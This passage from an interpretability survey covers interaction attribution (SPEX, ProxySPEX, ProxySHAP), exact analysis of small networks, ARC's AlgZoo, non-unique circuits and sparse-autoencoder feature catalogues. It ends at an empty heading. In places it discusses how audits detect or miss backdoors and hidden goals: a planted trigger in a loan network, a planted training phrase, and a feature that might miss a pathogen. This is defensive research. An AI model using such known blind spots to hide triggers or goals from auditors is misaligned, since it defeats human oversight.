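For an input with 100 parts, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this about tenfold by assuming that interactions nest, meaning that if a set of parts has a large coefficient, most of the sets that leave out one of its members do too. They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, using lists from SPEX with an R² above 0.9. For the largest coefficients on each list, more than 80% of these smaller sets were also among the largest.

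A model's interactions can be nested even if it does not build complicated rules out of simple ones. For example, a network that responds only when three particular words appear together has one Harsanyi interaction, and no single word or pair has any effect without the rest. But its Fourier list contains all eight subsets of the three words with equal coefficients, so it is perfectly nested. Some of the nesting that the researchers found may therefore come from the Fourier basis.

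ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Run the model on random masks of the input, between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) of them. For 100 parts, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a collection of small decision trees, each trained to correct the combined errors of the ones before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly, which requires no further runs of the model.
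4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 are enough to match the accuracy of the whole collection.
5. Optionally, re-estimate those coefficients from the original runs.

Decision trees suit nested interactions because a tree grows one split at a time, each time choosing the part that most improves its predictions. If the members of a large interaction also have large effects individually, splitting on one of them leads the tree towards the others. In a parity of five parts, no single part has any average effect, so the tree has nothing to guide its first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random sets of five parts with no smaller terms.

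The tests on real models used reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions, which had 60 to 85 parts. The question-answering models were Llama models with three or eight billion parameters (the main text and the appendix disagree). ProxySPEX predicted the outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a model that used only single parts, and its lead grew with the number of runs. With so few runs, SPEX often did no better than the single-part model. Total time fell about threefold for reviews and fivefold for images, which was less than the saving in runs because fitting the trees also takes time.

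The same method works when the parts are attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Butler and colleagues switched off 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the model's accuracy on history questions each time. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. In the model's first three layers, the heads contributed mostly independently. In the last three, interactions mattered more, particularly between heads in the same layer.

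### ProxySHAP

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX returns the trees' interactions, which can differ from the network's. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits boosted trees, but it can then use the same runs to estimate the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict and add them to the result. With this correction, the answer becomes exact once the analyst has tried every mask. They also found a way to read interactions off the trees in polynomial time, whereas ProxySPEX's method can take time exponential in a tree's depth.

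Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the other leading methods, often by orders of magnitude. Measuring these errors requires knowing the true values of the interactions. The researchers computed those values by trying every mask only for inputs with at most 25 parts. For larger tables of data, they mostly explained models that were collections of trees, for which exact answers are available. They recognise that this could favour a method based on trees, but report that ProxySHAP's advantage also holds for transformers and other kinds of network.

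The correction is least useful for long inputs, where it is most wanted. Its random error grows quickly with the number of parts and the order of the interactions, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. For longer inputs with n parts, it needs well over n^(k−1) runs for interactions of order k, which means well over a million for triples among 1,000 parts. On a model that matches images to text, with 60 to 72 parts, the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results. ProxySHAP works with more than 1,000 parts, but only without the correction, so its output still describes the trees.

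*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* cites SPEX and ProxySPEX as a practical route to interaction-based explanations of long inputs. They are practical as long as the interactions involve few parts. Converting a list of Fourier coefficients into Harsanyi interactions multiplies any error by 2^k for an interaction of order k. If the network contains an AND of ten parts, its effect is spread over 1,024 tiny Fourier coefficients, and a list of the 200 largest could easily omit all of them.

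### What a high R² guarantees

R² is an average over random masks, so it can be expressed in terms of Fourier coefficients. Bun (2022), in *Lecture Notes 2*, proves that the variance of a function over random inputs equals the sum of its squared coefficients, excluding the constant term. An approximate list therefore loses R² in proportion to the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients, with omitted coefficients treated as zero. It can omit many coefficients without losing much R² if each is small enough.

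Suppose the output rises by w when k particular parts are all present. A random mask keeps all k with probability 2^(−k), so this rule adds about w²·2^(−k) to the variance. The table gives this amount for w = 10. An increase of 10 in log-odds can raise a token's probability from 0.7% to 99.3%.

| Parts in the rule | Variance it adds | Expected number of 10,000 random masks that keep them all |
|---|---|---|
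| 5 | 3.0 | 313 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 9.8 |
| 15 | 0.0031 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If the rest of the output has a variance of 1, a list that omits the 20-part rule but is otherwise perfect has a true R² of 0.9999. Its measured R² would probably be exactly 1, because there is only a 1% chance that any of the 10,000 test masks keeps all 20 parts. If the list were built from 43,000 random masks, the chance that any of them kept all 20 would be about 4%. Kushilevitz and Mansour's guarantee doesn't help in practice either, because the rule's coefficients are each about 0.00001, and at a threshold that low the number of runs is astronomical, even though it is polynomial.

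The rule still affects the one input the list is supposed to explain. The original, unmasked prompt contains all 20 parts, so the list is wrong there by the full 10 units. In the ten-part experiments, an R² of 0.997 limited the error on any single mask to 1.75 standard deviations, because each mask made up 1/1,024 of the average. With 1,000 parts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 10^149 standard deviations.

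This omission is easy to detect by running the model once on the unmasked prompt and comparing the output with the list's prediction. Another 1,000 runs, each with a single part masked, would identify the 20 parts responsible, because masking any one of them lowers the output by 10. Random masks miss the rule because nearly all of them remove about half of the input, so inputs close to the real prompt are hardly tested.

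Sampling differently also helps. Thies and colleagues first pick how many parts to keep, with every number from 0 to n equally likely, and then pick which ones. A mask then keeps all 20 parts with probability 1/21, compared with about one in a million for coin flips, so the rule would show up in both the fit and the score. But some rules would remain hidden. For example, a rule that requires ten parts to be present and ten others to be absent would apply to only one mask in 3.9 million.

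## Complete analyses of very small networks

Sampling tests only a tiny fraction of the masked versions of a long input. For some very small networks, researchers have accounted for every possible input by analyzing the parameters, without running the network on each one.

### Turning a network into a decision diagram

The cleanest results come from binarised networks, in which every signal is on or off. Each neuron is then a rule of logic, and so is the whole network. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with three inputs that outputs 1 whenever

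1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The weights look arbitrary, but the rule is simple: the output is 1 when at least two of the conditions "A on", "B on" and "C off" hold. A decision diagram expresses the same rule as a series of tests:

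1. Test A, then test B.
2. If both are on, output 1. If both are off, output 0.
3. If exactly one is on, test C. Output 1 if C is off and 0 if it is on.

A decision tree would need two copies of the test of C, one for each path to it. The diagram merges them because C alone determines the output in the same way on both paths, even though the running total is 1.15 on one and 0.95 on the other.

A diagram makes it easy to count the inputs that produce a 1. With A on, three of the four settings of B and C lead to 1, and with A off only one does, so the neuron outputs 1 on four of its eight inputs. The work grows with the size of the diagram, not the number of inputs, so an analyst can count over far more inputs than anyone could run through the network. A diagram of the bank's loan network from the first section would expose the planted trigger, because the count would come to 262,912 approved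 forms, while the rule "income AND no default" approves only 262,144.

The more paths merge, the smaller the diagram. In the worst case, a neuron with n inputs needs about 2^(n/2) tests. If the weights are whole numbers, the running total can take only a limited number of values, and paths that reach the same total at the same point can merge. The number of tests is then at most proportional to n·W, where W is the sum of the sizes of the weights and the threshold. Multiplying all the weights by a power of ten can turn decimals into whole numbers, but each extra decimal place makes W ten times as large. Shi and colleagues tried this on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

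To compile a whole network, the researchers compile each neuron, connect the results the way the neurons are connected, and merge everything into one diagram of a more general type. Their main example was a network that distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy. Its inputs were black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, so there were 2^256 (about 10^77) possible inputs. Its exact diagram had 5,900 nodes.

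The diagram revealed behavior that a test set would probably have missed. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough to guarantee the answer "0", whatever the other 253 pixels were. The researchers could therefore draw something that looked like a 1 around those three pixels, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also found a block of pixels near the middle of the image that never affected the output.

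They then trained two copies of a similar network to tell 1s from 2s, with different random starting values. The copies were 98.18% and 96.93% accurate. Averaged over every possible image, flipping the first copy's answer took 11.77 pixel changes, but flipping the second copy's took only 3.62. Nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, so the averages for real test digits, 4.47 and 2.61, are probably more relevant. That gap is still larger than one would expect from the accuracies.

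In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built a similar compiler for networks whose parameters are also binary. Each neuron in such a network checks whether at least a certain number of conditions hold, as in the three-input example, and rules of this kind have small diagrams.

### Listing every reason for one decision

A diagram covers all inputs, but someone who has received a decision may want only its minimal sufficient reasons. These are the sets of input values that guarantee the decision but would no longer do so if any value were removed. Suppose the three-input neuron receives A on, B on and C off. Any two of these values guarantee an output of 1 and no single value does, so the complete list is {A on, B on}, {A on, C off} and {B on, C off}.

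*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) pairs these reasons with contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of inputs whose change is enough to flip the output. In this example, the contrastive explanations happen to be the same three pairs as the sufficient reasons. In general, each sufficient reason is a minimal set that includes at least one input from every contrastive explanation, so a complete list of either kind is enough to work out the other.

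The list of sufficient reasons can be much longer than the list of contrastive explanations. If an input has 40 parts and the contrastive explanations are 20 separate pairs, each sufficient reason consists of one part from each pair. That gives 2^20 sufficient reasons, or about a million.

Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid some of this computation by requiring a reason to hold only on a sample of inputs. They can then find all the contrastive explanations, or a single sufficient reason, in polynomial time without access to the model's internals. However, a reason that holds on the sample can fail on other inputs. In their example, the model has four on/off inputs, and the sample contains seven of the 16 possible settings. In those seven, the output is 1 whenever the first input is on, so that input alone counts as a sufficient reason, but the other nine settings include a counterexample.

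Other recent work keeps the full guarantee but looks for only one reason at a time, so it can handle larger networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave similarly into a smaller network, which outputs a range that always contains the original output. A reason that fixes the answer across the whole range also fixes it for the original network, though it may include inputs that the original didn't need. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use a related approximation to discard irrelevant inputs without testing them in a particular order, and they measure how far the result could be from a minimal reason. They describe their method as the first to scale to large networks while also shrinking the explanations.

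In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use a general-purpose logic solver to compute formulas that explain a network's decisions. They fix some neurons in the on or off state that the given input produces, which leaves the solver fewer cases to consider, and the resulting formula is still provably correct. This let them explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't handle, on handwritten digits, traffic signs and medical data, though these networks are far smaller than language models. Each formula covers only a region around one input, and the researchers acknowledge that their formulas remain "large and complex".

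### Listing the linear pieces

A ReLU network can be described by a finite list of linear regions, even when its inputs are continuous and can't be listed in a finite table. Each neuron is either active throughout a region or inactive throughout it, so a network with N neurons has at most 2^N regions.

Depth lets a network with few neurons produce many linear pieces. As the input goes from 0 to 1, two ReLU neurons can make the output rise from 0 to 1 and then fall back to 0. If the next layer does the same to that output, the result rises and falls twice. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 linear pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons with one input can produce at most 21.

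Ordinary networks don't seem to use depth this way. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that when the parameters are random, the average number of regions grows no faster than roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In their experiments, the count stayed far below the theoretical maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would have helped.

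A number far below the maximum can still be large. With 1,000 neurons and ten inputs, the maximum, 2^N, is about 10^301. The bound is about 10^23, leaving aside a factor that depends on how the parameters are set. A single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can reach about the same number.

Even a list of a few thousand regions would be hard to read. Each entry needs inequalities that define the region and a formula with a coefficient for every input. Neighbouring regions often differ only in whether one neuron is on, and their formulas may be almost the same. A network that outputs the largest of 100 numbers needs at least 100 regions, one for each number that might be the largest. The phrase "output the largest" describes what the network does in all of them, but it isn't on the list, so the analyst has to notice the pattern.

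### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

One way to test an explanation of how a network works is to see what can be proved with it. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to output the largest of K numbers. Their models had one layer, with attention heads but no feed-forward neurons. They aimed to prove a lower bound on the models' accuracy with as little computation as possible.

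Suppose there are four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A simplified version of a shorter proof would go like this:

1. Guess the mechanism: the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output.
2. Ignoring position, the attention a number attracts depends on that number and on the last one in the sequence. Calculate all 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores from the parameters, and check that larger numbers get higher ones.
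3. Calculate another 4,096 values for how much attending to each number raises the score of each possible answer.
4. For each possible largest number, assume that the other three are whatever would do the most damage, and check whether the right answer still wins.

This takes thousands of calculations instead of millions, but the proof has to count a sequence as wrong whenever it can't rule out an error, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the real one. If the guess in step 1 is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy drops sharply. Gross and colleagues found that understanding the network better allowed more efficient proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade an interpretation's faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together and works on explanations from any source.

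The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". An explanation always leaves small discrepancies that look like noise, and a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all push in the same harmful direction. If 100 discrepancies of 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1.0. These errors compound as they feed from one part of the model into the next. The researchers were also unable to shorten the copying part of the proof much (step 3 above), and they say that the proofs brought no qualitatively new insights. The work used a toy task and models without the feed-forward layers that real language models have.

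### How much of AlgZoo has an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, does not require proof. It asks for an estimate of a model's accuracy deduced from the parameters instead of from test runs. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The best-studied ones process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

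| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter model led to a hand-built version that always picks the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. After the model processes both numbers, its first neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. Its second neuron holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0. The output layer gives position one a score of 2 − 0 = 2 and position two a score of 0 − 2 = −2, so the model picks the 3.

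The trained model does nearly the same thing with slightly uneven weights. ARC went through its six linear regions. In four of them, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the model compares the numbers with coefficients that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it errs only when the numbers are almost equal. The predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while random testing would take tens of thousands of runs.

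ARC also has a stricter standard called surprise accounting. An explanation is complete if the coincidences it relies on total no more bits than the selection that training applied to the parameters. A yes/no check counts as one bit. The ten-parameter analysis totals about 40 bits, mostly for signs that had to be right and for the two pairs of coefficients that had to match, and ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about that much selection. Checking regions one by one would fail this standard in a deeper model, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon need more bits than the parameters take up.

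For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to keep the analysis short, and roughly matched the efficiency of random testing. The 432-parameter model was too deep for that approach, so ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one. Another holds how much the latest number raises that maximum. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one, and two more hold the same kind of gap but each leave one other recent number out of the maximum. Extending this idea produced a hand-built model with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to the hand-built design or control the errors in its approximations. ARC would regard even matching random testing on this model as a major breakthrough.

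A related problem is estimating a network's average output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that, for wide networks with random parameters, tracking statistics such as the mean and variance from layer to layer gives better estimates than testing on random inputs with the same amount of arithmetic. The paper conjectures that some such method can match random testing on any network, including trained ones, given information about how training selected the parameters.

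ARC argues that understanding these models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, since a language model can easily do the same tasks. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because a larger network has room for a tidier method, judging by the hand-built model with 22 neurons. The trained model may be confusing partly because it had only 16.

### When many explanations fit

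In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has only one good explanation. They trained networks on simple logical tasks such as exclusive-or (XOR), where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, and then for ways to interpret each circuit as logic gates. Second, they started with an algorithm for XOR and looked for places in the network whose activations match its steps.

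One XOR network had 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, making roughly 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation. A second approach gave 159 ways of mapping an algorithm onto the network. Wider networks had more explanations. A network trained on handwritten digits had 3,209 circuits.

An invented circuit shows how one set of neurons can have several interpretations. One neuron outputs the number of inputs that are on, and a second outputs 1 only if both are on. The circuit's output is the first minus twice the second, which is XOR. If we call the first neuron "true" when it is above zero, it is an OR gate, and the circuit computes "at least one, but not both". If we call it "true" when it is zero, it is a NOR gate, and the circuit computes "not none and not both". The parameters fit both readings equally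 well. The difference between these two interpretations is harmless, and a count of interpretations doesn't show how many differ in a way that matters.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a search may find multiple circuits for the same behaviour. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, so a complete list should include them all. The remedy in that case is to run more targeted interventions. The paper notes that Méloux and colleagues also found many incompatible explanations for random networks, so finding an explanation that fits is weak evidence that training produced the mechanism it describes.

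Wider networks make this worse, and training for sparsity helps only a little, according to *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026), which tested small networks on logical tasks. Networks trained on simpler tasks had a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits around it. This suggests that some of the 85 XOR circuits may be the same mechanism with different redundant components.

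There is evidence of this in larger networks too. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that circuits with different connections were largely interchangeable. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive search to a small piece of each of three language models with between one and two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose first step has the answer "Simba" and whose final answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question's first step. This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases.

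Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons, and sometimes just one, were enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do this. That was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the data. The search covered only 12 preselected neurons per question, so there could be further alternatives elsewhere in the models.

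Another reply is that nobody should have expected a unique explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the interpretation of a circuit depends on the level of detail one chooses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention, not by whether it matches one "real" structure. Méloux and colleagues also consider this pragmatic position, along with stricter criteria for people who want a single answer.

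A third option is to list something provably unique. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, prove that with enough samples one can recover a certain spectrum, a set of numbers describing how a network transforms information from layer to layer. They warn that this spectrum is not the object people can read.

The pragmatic reply works well for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, since any circuit that works is enough. It is less convincing for someone who wants to show that a model lacks some ability, because disabling one circuit for a behaviour proves little if another circuit can produce it. Descriptions of the input–output rule avoid this problem. Once an analyst fixes the order in which a decision diagram tests its inputs, each function has exactly one fully merged diagram, so all 85 XOR circuits would compile to the same one.

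## Catalogues of features inside language models

A language model is far too large to compile into a decision diagram, so researchers have tried to list the variables inside it instead. Individual neurons are poor units for such a list because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition, in which a model spreads each feature over many neurons, would explain this, because each neuron would then take part in many features.

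### How features share dimensions

A layer with two dimensions can hold three features if their directions point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, one projects the activation onto that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero, as a ReLU neuron does. If only feature A is active, with strength 1, the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If B is also active with strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B are each read at half strength. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only when features are sparse, that is, when few are active at once.

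In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder, which replaces negative values with zero, can recover both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Larger spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If cosines of up to 0.2 are allowed, a standard argument guarantees room for at least 6 × 10^17 directions, but with a limit of 0.1 it guarantees only about 28,000. For any fixed limit, the number grows exponentially with the dimension, so the space's capacity alone does not usefully limit the length of a feature list.

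Computing new features takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that must compute many yes/no features at once, with inputs and outputs in superposition. One task is to rearrange m features into a new order. A design that can produce any of the m! possible orders needs different parameters for each, which takes about m·log m bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has about n² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least roughly m·log m. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas about log m neurons can be enough to store m features. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit.

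For a layer of 10,000 neurons, the limit is around ten million features, ignoring constant factors. A complete list of that size would be long, but a computer could store it. The limit applies to designs that can handle every task in a family, and a network that does one very regular task could need far fewer neurons per feature. The construction also assumes that only a few input features are active at a time.

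### What a sparse autoencoder does

In the wind turbine example, we knew the directions in advance. Nobody knows them for a trained language model, so researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to find them. It takes an activation x from one place in the model and works in two steps:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i · d_i

The first step calculates a strength f_i for each of many learned directions d_i, and the second adds the directions up in those strengths to rebuild the activation. The set of directions is the dictionary. Each direction in it is an entry, which may or may not match a feature that the model really uses. Training adjusts all the parameters to minimise

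‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i,

with each d_i scaled to length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion recorded activations from a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method. Finding the sparsest exact combination of dictionary entries is NP-hard, and a more powerful search might find features that the model itself cannot recover from its activations. A sparse autoencoder has about the same structure as the model's own layers, so it should be about as good at recovering features as they are.

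If this worked perfectly, a finished dictionary would list everything the model represents at that point in its processing. Completing the list seemed to depend on the autoencoder's size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that because language models learn many concepts, autoencoders must be very large to recover all the relevant features.

### The strong feature hypothesis

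*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) sets out what one has to believe for a finished dictionary of features to be a full description of a network. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, starts from the idea that networks represent features as directions. The weak form of this hypothesis is that some or many features are directions, and the strong form is that all or nearly all are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many examples of something doesn't show that there is nothing else.

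A full description also requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If both this and the strong form hold, a large enough catalogue describes the entire computation. The autoencoder then has to identify every direction correctly.

Smith gives an example in which a larger dictionary is worse. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using six features, three for colour (red, blue and green) and three for shape (circle, triangle and square), so that each object activates one colour and one shape. An autoencoder with a large enough dictionary might instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle".

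The training objective favours the nine-entry dictionary of colour-shape combinations over the six-entry dictionary of separate colours and shapes. If the directions for "red" and "circle" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the six-entry dictionary reconstructs a red circle with a total strength of 2. A single "red circle" entry that points halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a 29% lower penalty. The difference in length grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with three values each make 30 features but 59,049 combinations. An analyst with the longer list would have no entry for "red" and might never notice that part of the model responds to colour alone. At the extreme, the dictionary could be a lookup table with one entry for every activation in its training data.

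Some variables may have no meaning that anyone could recognise in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a model has similar variables, someone who tried to label them by looking at the texts that activate them would probably fail.

Smith's deeper objection is that a system can act on knowledge it never represents explicitly, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program needs some representation of the board, but a collection of circuits and heuristics could produce legal knight moves without any one of them representing the rule for how knights move. Similarly, when the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after a long search, its reasons may exist only in the search as a whole. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, a complete catalogue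 of its features could have no entry for the goal.

The essay doesn't show that language models work like this. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside one, and accepts that they represent many interesting things explicitly. Smith therefore objects to guarantees, not to looking for examples of worrying features.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong", mainly because of a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how the feature tracks the concept still needs explaining. This is a good argument against treating the list of features as the whole explanation. It is weaker against a list that also includes the connections between features, which Elhage and colleagues originally said safety would require.

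Defenders of the features programme have also been more flexible than the strong hypothesis suggests. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features or features are just a convenient description. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread widened the definition of a linear representation to include features with several dimensions, provided they add together and scaling a feature represents its intensity. This answers the objection that some features aren't single directions, but a standard dictionary still lists only single directions.

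### What 34 million entries covered

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the best-known attempt at a large catalogue. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the typical error was at most 59% of the activations' standard deviation.

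Many entries were recognisable, including ones for famous people, countries and errors in code, and some responded to pictures even though the dictionaries were trained only on text. However, about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones.

The researchers checked coverage by looking for entries that matched concepts clearly present in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but they found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own entry depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. By this rule, a dictionary would need about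 a billion live entries to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Templeton and colleagues thought their list was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, even for this one layer. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. The frequency rule implies that a dictionary would have to be enormous to include a feature for a phrase planted in a few training documents, although nobody has tested the rule on anything that rare.

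A dictionary of features can lack an entry for a concept that the model represents, because other entries may identify it in combination. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This is a fair defence of the dictionary as a description of activations, but it means that an auditor can't conclude from a missing entry that the model doesn't represent the concept.

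Labels add a further complication, because one that fits only an entry's strongest activations is a poor guide to what the entry does the rest of the time. One famous entry responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all of its strongest activations come from text about the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the entry is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already reported that weaker activations include similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

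### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries keep some entries from smaller ones and add new ones, but they also divide others into more specific entries, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found earthquake entries in the two larger dictionaries that had no equivalent in the smallest. They also found that the smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. If dictionaries were approaching one true list, a larger dictionary should instead keep the entries of a smaller one and add to them. The San Francisco entries point in similar directions, so an analyst could group them again, but would have to decide how many groups there should be.

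In absorption, a specific entry activates in place of a general one on some of the text where both should activate. Every elephant is an animal, so text about elephants should activate both an "animal" entry and an "elephant" entry. The autoencoder can lower its penalty for active entries by building the "animal" direction into the "elephant" entry and leaving the "animal" entry off. The "animal" entry then seems to cover all animals but fails to activate on elephants. In a safety check, an entry labelled "biological weapons" could likewise fail to activate on one particular pathogen, and nobody could tell this from its label.

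Larger dictionaries tend to have more absorption. Shi and colleagues summarise results from SAEBench, a benchmark that compares more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved reconstruction for every type but increased absorption for all except the Matryoshka autoencoder. That type trains nested dictionaries together, so the first few thousand entries have to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Training therefore favours keeping general entries general.

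*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether there is a single true list of features. When the researchers moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others could only replace entries it already had. The researchers then trained another autoencoder on the directions in the larger dictionary, and it broke many of them into simpler parts. For example, it split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

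A small dictionary leaves out features, and a large one contains entries that aren't basic. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units in another way or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. Choosing by task is reasonable for studying a particular behaviour, but it doesn't help with a claim about everything in the model, because the list then depends partly on the size the analyst chose.

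### What the reconstruction leaves out

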